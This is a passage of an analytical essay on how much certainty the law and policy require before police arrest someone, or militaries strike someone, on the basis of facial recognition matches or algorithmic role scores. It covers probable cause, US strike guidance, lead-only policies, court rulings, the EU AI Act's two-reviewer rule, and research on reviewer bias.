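The Fourth Amendment allows no warrant "but upon probable cause" (quoted in Luckett, 2025). Recording Law's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Facial Recognition Arrest* (2026) describes probable cause as a practical judgement that there is a "fair probability" the person committed the offence. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that the standard was "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages". Police had found cocaine in a car with three men, none of whom admitted owning it, and arrested all three. The court upheld the arrest of one, reasoning that any or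 all of them could have been involved. If only one had been, and nothing singled him out, the chance that any given man was involved would have been one in three.

Probable cause may therefore be well below 91 per cent. An arrest at 40 per cent satisfies the decision rule only if a wrong arrest is at most two thirds as bad as a missed one. That assumption is easier to defend if the arrest leads to an afternoon of questions than if it leads to six months in jail, as Kimberlee Williams's did.

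Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Read literally, this would forbid almost every attack, since some doubt nearly always remains. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it said it understood the rule to apply only when substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. Article 57 also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets aren't civilians.

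The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but a 2023 revision of the Pentagon's law of war manual directs commanders to presume that people are protected from attack unless the available information indicates otherwise. A role score raises the question of how much doubt is too much. If an army knows only that one in ten people on a list doesn't belong there, then as far as it knows, each person has a one in ten chance of being listed by mistake. Approving the whole list without examining each person is hard to reconcile with presuming that people are civilians.

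### "Near certainty"

In May 2013, Barack Obama approved the most detailed public American standard for strikes. The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) required near certainty, before an attack on a named "high-value terrorist", that he was the lawful target, that he was at the place of the attack, and that the attack would not injure or kill non-combatants. Officials also had to conclude that capture was not feasible, and that neither the local government nor any other reasonable alternative could deal with the threat.

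The document does not define "near certainty". If it meant 95 per cent confidence in each of the two main conditions, and the errors were independent, about one strike in ten would fail at least one condition. At 99 per cent, about one in 50 would. Two officials could sign the same form even if one took near certainty to mean 90 per cent and the other 99.

The standard for the man's role was weaker in its wording. He had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans, but senior officials needed only to "conclude with confidence" that he did. The guidance required them to consider credible information that cast doubt on that conclusion. The agency proposing his name had to write a profile noting conflicting reports and gaps in the intelligence. Officials also had to check every year whether the evidence still supported each name on the list. These duties would have helped keep doubts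 visible as the file passed between offices.

A separate track covered terrorist targets other than named people. The examples visible in the released text are vehicles carrying bombs and infrastructure such as explosives stores. Redactions hide what else was eligible, so outsiders can't tell whether a group of unidentified men could qualify. The attackers still needed near certainty that a lawful target was present and that no non-combatants would be harmed. Officials from eight departments and agencies reviewed each named person, but for the other targets they reviewed the general plan. The agency carrying out the attack then chose specific targets by a process described in that plan.

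The guidance directed agencies to use all reasonably available resources to establish a target's identity, which suggests that its drafters saw the danger of attacking unidentified people. But its protection for non-combatants depended on a definition that excluded anyone "targetable as part of a belligerent party". If officials assumed that unknown men near a target were militants, they could be nearly certain that a strike would kill no non-combatants, even without knowing who anyone was.

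The president could also approve exceptions in extraordinary cases. Agencies could ask him to vary an approved plan when a fleeting opportunity arose, but the changed plan normally still had to meet both near-certainty conditions.

### The rules since then

Donald Trump replaced the guidance in his first term. The visible parts of his rules let commanders decide on attacks within general "operating principles", according to Middle East Eye. Just Security's *Assessing Biden's Counterterrorism Rules* notes that Trump's rules still required near certainty that no civilians would be hurt. Joe Biden then again required the president to approve targets personally, except in self-defence, and required the US ambassador's agreement.

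Biden's version also stated the role requirement more clearly. It required near certainty that the person was a member of an approved terrorist group, according to Just Security's *Assessing Biden’s New Policy Framework for Counterterrorism Direct Action*. The article adds that the practical meaning of this is unclear, since a recent strike in Somalia under the same standard had reportedly caused an unexpected casualty. Even a 99 per cent standard allows some bad results, so one doesn't show that the officials were careless. Testing the standard would require comparing many stated judgements of near certainty with what investigators later found. The ACLU called "near certainty" a vague and permissive term that officials had repeatedly used to excuse harm.

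In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that loosened Biden's limits and widened the range of people whom commanders may attack, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. CBS described the directive as a return to the approach of Trump's first term. Its text still seems to be secret, so it isn't clear whether commanders must still be nearly certain of anything before attacking.

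The boat strikes show the same gap. Just Security's list of questions for officials includes what level of certainty they require before attacking a person, how many forms of identification they need and whether "affiliates of affiliates" can be targeted. Published accounts of the campaign give no figure for the certainty required. If the authorised target is any boat carrying drugs for a listed group, a commander could be 99 per cent sure that a boat met this standard and still not know whether the people aboard were smugglers, hired hands or passengers.

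### "Lead only" policies

Police forces usually try to prevent wrongful arrests by telling officers to treat a face match only as an investigative lead. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) offers its members a model policy under which facial recognition "does not by itself establish probable cause". Jacksonville Beach had a lead-only policy when its officer obtained the warrant for Robert Dillon. Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police wrongly arrested over a forged cheque, alleges in his lawsuit that Florence, Kentucky, had such a policy too.

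One weakness of such a policy is that it doesn't specify what evidence an officer must add to the lead. An officer can add a lineup and believe the rule is satisfied. But in the earlier example, a lineup after a face search multiplied the odds by only 1.2, and a detective would need evidence that multiplies them by ten to get from even odds to ten to one.

Policies are also hard to enforce. They are instructions from an employer, and a judge can't tell that an officer has ignored one if the officer leaves the face search out of the warrant application. In Cleveland, police investigating the killing of Blake Story used a face search to identify Qeyeon Tolbert as a suspect. The ACLU of Ohio says police hid the face search from the judge who approved a search of his home. The trial judge later threw out the evidence found there, and prosecutors appealed.

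A Maryland appeals court reversed another man's conviction because prosecutors had disclosed the face search too late for him to challenge it. According to the Public Justice Center, the prosecutors couldn't name the program that had produced the identification. Without the name, nobody could have looked up the program's error rate or asked what its scores meant.

### What two judges decided

In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky gave the lead-only principle some legal force. In *Osorio v. Kilmer*, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's suit against the Florence detective who had arranged his arrest. According to ID Tech, he ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also found "good reason" to believe that the detective would not have gotten his warrant with a fuller account of the identification.

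The detective, Ryan Kilmer, denies wrongdoing. He argued that he had qualified immunity, which protects US officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. Meredith denied him immunity at this stage of the lawsuit, when a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Kilmer did. It doesn't bind other federal courts either. But a detective who relies on a match alone now has reason to fear having to pay damages if the match is wrong.

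A detective who adds a lineup to a face search may be less likely to be held liable. In August 2025, a federal judge in Detroit ruled for the officer whom Porcha Woodruff had sued over her arrest, although the ACLU (2024) had argued in the case that a witness's identification is inherently suggestive if the suspect comes solely from a face search. The judge still called the arrest and detention "troubling for many reasons", according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025). The two rulings are compatible if courts give even weak corroboration some weight.

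Detroit had accepted a stricter rule by then, though too late to prevent Woodruff's arrest. The 2024 settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit bars police from arresting someone based solely on a face match, or on a match followed directly by a photo lineup. Before police show a witness the suspect's picture, they must have independent, reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. The settlement also requires training and an audit of earlier cases in which police used face recognition to obtain warrants. A court can enforce the settlement for four years.

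In the known cases, this rule would have done much more than a lead-only policy. Police put both Woodruff and Dillon in lineups because a face search had produced their names, so the rule would have stopped those lineups unless officers first found other evidence against them. It would not prevent every mistake, because people can disagree about what counts as "independent and reliable." For example, a criminal record may seem to support a match without linking the person to the crime being investigated.

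ID Tech reports that a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to restrict the use of face matches in arrest warrants. If passed, the law would cover every police force in the state. Unlike the Detroit settlement, which expires after four years, it would have no end date unless legislators set one.

### Is a second reviewer enough?

The European Union's AI Act goes further than these American rules. Article 14 bars anyone from acting on an identification from a remote biometric system, such as a police face search, until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But if legislators consider the second check disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a mistake can lead to detention. The Act doesn't cover military or national security uses. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the two-person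 requirement from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The Act doesn't expressly require that the first reviewer's answer be kept from the second. An explanatory passage allows one of the two to be the person who operated the system. If that person chooses a candidate and then asks a colleague to confirm the choice, the colleague knows what answer to expect.

Detroit had something similar when it arrested Woodruff. Eight people had endorsed the identification or the paperwork that relied on it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), an analyst chose Woodruff from the 73 candidates the search returned. A second analyst reviewed his choice, and a manager confirmed it. The carjacking victim then picked her from a lineup that included a mugshot of her from eight years earlier. The detective requested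 a warrant, and a captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved it.

The detective realised the mistake as soon as she saw Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant and had a large rose tattoo on her arm. The woman in the video was not visibly pregnant. But the warrant was valid, and the magistrate told the detective that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss it. The jail released Woodruff on bond that evening, but the charges lasted another 19 days. Each approval had made the process harder to stop, so reviewers who can block an arrest should also have the power to reverse one.

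### Knowing what a colleague thinks

*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a colleague's opinion can sway a second reviewer. In the experiment, 195 people recruited online watched 36 short videos of men walking down a corridor. After each video, they read that a super-recogniser had judged the next face a match, had judged it not a match, or had not seen it. They then saw a photograph and decided whether it showed the man in the video. The super-recogniser was fictional, and the verdicts were right half the time.

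The percentages below come from the average scores in the paper.

| What participants read | True matches they recognised | Strangers they wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The super-recogniser said "match" | 83.5% | 24.5% |
| No verdict | 82.3% | 21.3% |
| The super-recogniser said "no match" | 75.5% | 16.6% |

The verdicts changed how readily people said "match" but hardly changed their ability to tell the men apart. These averages give a sensitivity of about 1.7 in all three conditions, and a response bias of about −0.14 after a "match" verdict and 0.14 after "no match".

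For wrongful arrests, the important comparison is between a false "match" verdict and no verdict, since police would rarely ask for a second opinion on a face they had already rejected. The false "match" verdict raised wrong acceptances by about three points, which was not statistically significant. A false "no match" verdict had a clearer effect, cutting the share of true matches that people recognised by about seven points. The experiment therefore shows that a colleague's verdict can sway people, but it is only weak evidence that a colleague's false "match" verdict makes a second reviewer more likely to accept the match.

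The effect in a police unit could be larger or smaller. Participants had to remember a face from a video about five seconds long, whereas police reviewers can compare two pictures side by side. But a colleague they know and trust might influence them more than a fictional expert. Participants who did better on a face memory test were no more resistant to the verdicts. However, the test scores didn't predict overall accuracy in this task, and only one participant scored high enough to count as a super-recogniser, so the result is weak evidence about experts.

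Curley and colleagues recommend that a second examiner work without knowing the first one's conclusion. This is sensible even if the bias is small, because hiding the conclusion takes little effort. It also helps the jury, which might otherwise mistake two connected opinions for independent ones.

Even with the answer hidden, the same lookalike can fool both reviewers, so their errors aren't independent. Suppose a system produces 100 false matches. Twenty are close lookalikes that each reviewer accepts 80 per cent of the time, and 80 are easier cases that each accepts 5 per cent of the time. A single reviewer would accept 20 of the 100. About 13 would get past both reviewers, nearly all of them close lookalikes, compared with four if errors were independent across all 100 cases.

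Adding a third person who looks at the same faces would still leave about ten. A person who looks at different evidence could do much better. In Woodruff's case, police had arrested a man in the stolen car. He identified the woman in an image as "Trinidad", the name the victim had also given, and said she was his Facebook friend. Tracing her account would have been a check that didn't depend on anyone's ability to compare faces. An agency can use seeded tests to find out whether its second reviewers catch errors that the first ones miss, but without close lookalikes the tests will make the second check seem better than it is.

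### The case for keeping these tools, and for banning them

Police value face searches because a photograph of a stranger is sometimes all they have. The Kentucky League of Cities says in its model policy that the technology makes crime easier to investigate and increases public safety. In the Cleveland murder case, police identified Tolbert only with the software, according to The Record's *Prosecutors say they can’t obtain murder conviction after judge throws out evidence*. Prosecutors say they can't convict him without what police found after the match, so he may go free even if he is guilty. But the judge threw out that evidence because of how police used the match, and prosecutors might still have it if police had disclosed the search and first gathered other evidence against him.

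Supporters can also point out that the alternative to a face search is often an eyewitness. Curley and colleagues cite an estimate that mistaken eyewitness identifications feature in 68 per cent of wrongful imprisonments, and a study in which 17 per cent of people comparing security footage with a suspect in the room matched the wrong person. This is a good argument for replacing a witness's guess with a face search, but not for the practice in Detroit and Jacksonville Beach, where police showed the software's lookalike to a witness and so combined the two sources of error.

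Militaries and their political leaders stress the harm hesitation can do. A White House spokesman defended the looser strike rules of 2025 by saying that Trump would not let "Biden-era bureaucracy" stop soldiers from doing their job, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump eases requirements on military raids and airstrikes* (2025). Some delays do let an attacker escape, which makes k large in the formula. A commander can also argue that software which finds the right man spares people a less precise attack would kill. Both arguments depend on the identification being right, so neither justifies accepting a weaker one when there is time to check it.

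Opponents of police facial recognition argue that the safeguards have already failed. The ACLU says in Williams's complaint that many jurisdictions ban it because it is unreliable, especially with grainy images and with Black people. Today's best algorithms have weakened the argument about accuracy, at least for good photographs. A stronger argument is that a ban is easier to enforce than a rule about how to use matches. A supervisor can easily check whether a force has face-search software, but not whether an officer really investigated further after a match, particularly if the officer leaves the match out of the file.

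A ban would also lose every correct lead, and nobody has published the figures needed to compare that loss with the wrongful arrests a ban would prevent. For police face searches, Detroit's rule seems better than a ban or a lead-only policy, provided officers must also tell the judge about the search. Under the rule, detectives can use a match to decide where to look, but they need evidence beyond a resemblance before they arrest anyone.

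The case for a ban is much stronger when a role score is the main reason to kill someone. A mistake then does the greatest possible harm, and no court can reverse it, so the probability needed is very high. No agency has published a test showing that its scores reach that probability. An army could still use role scores to choose whom to investigate, and require separate evidence about each person before anyone proposes an attack.
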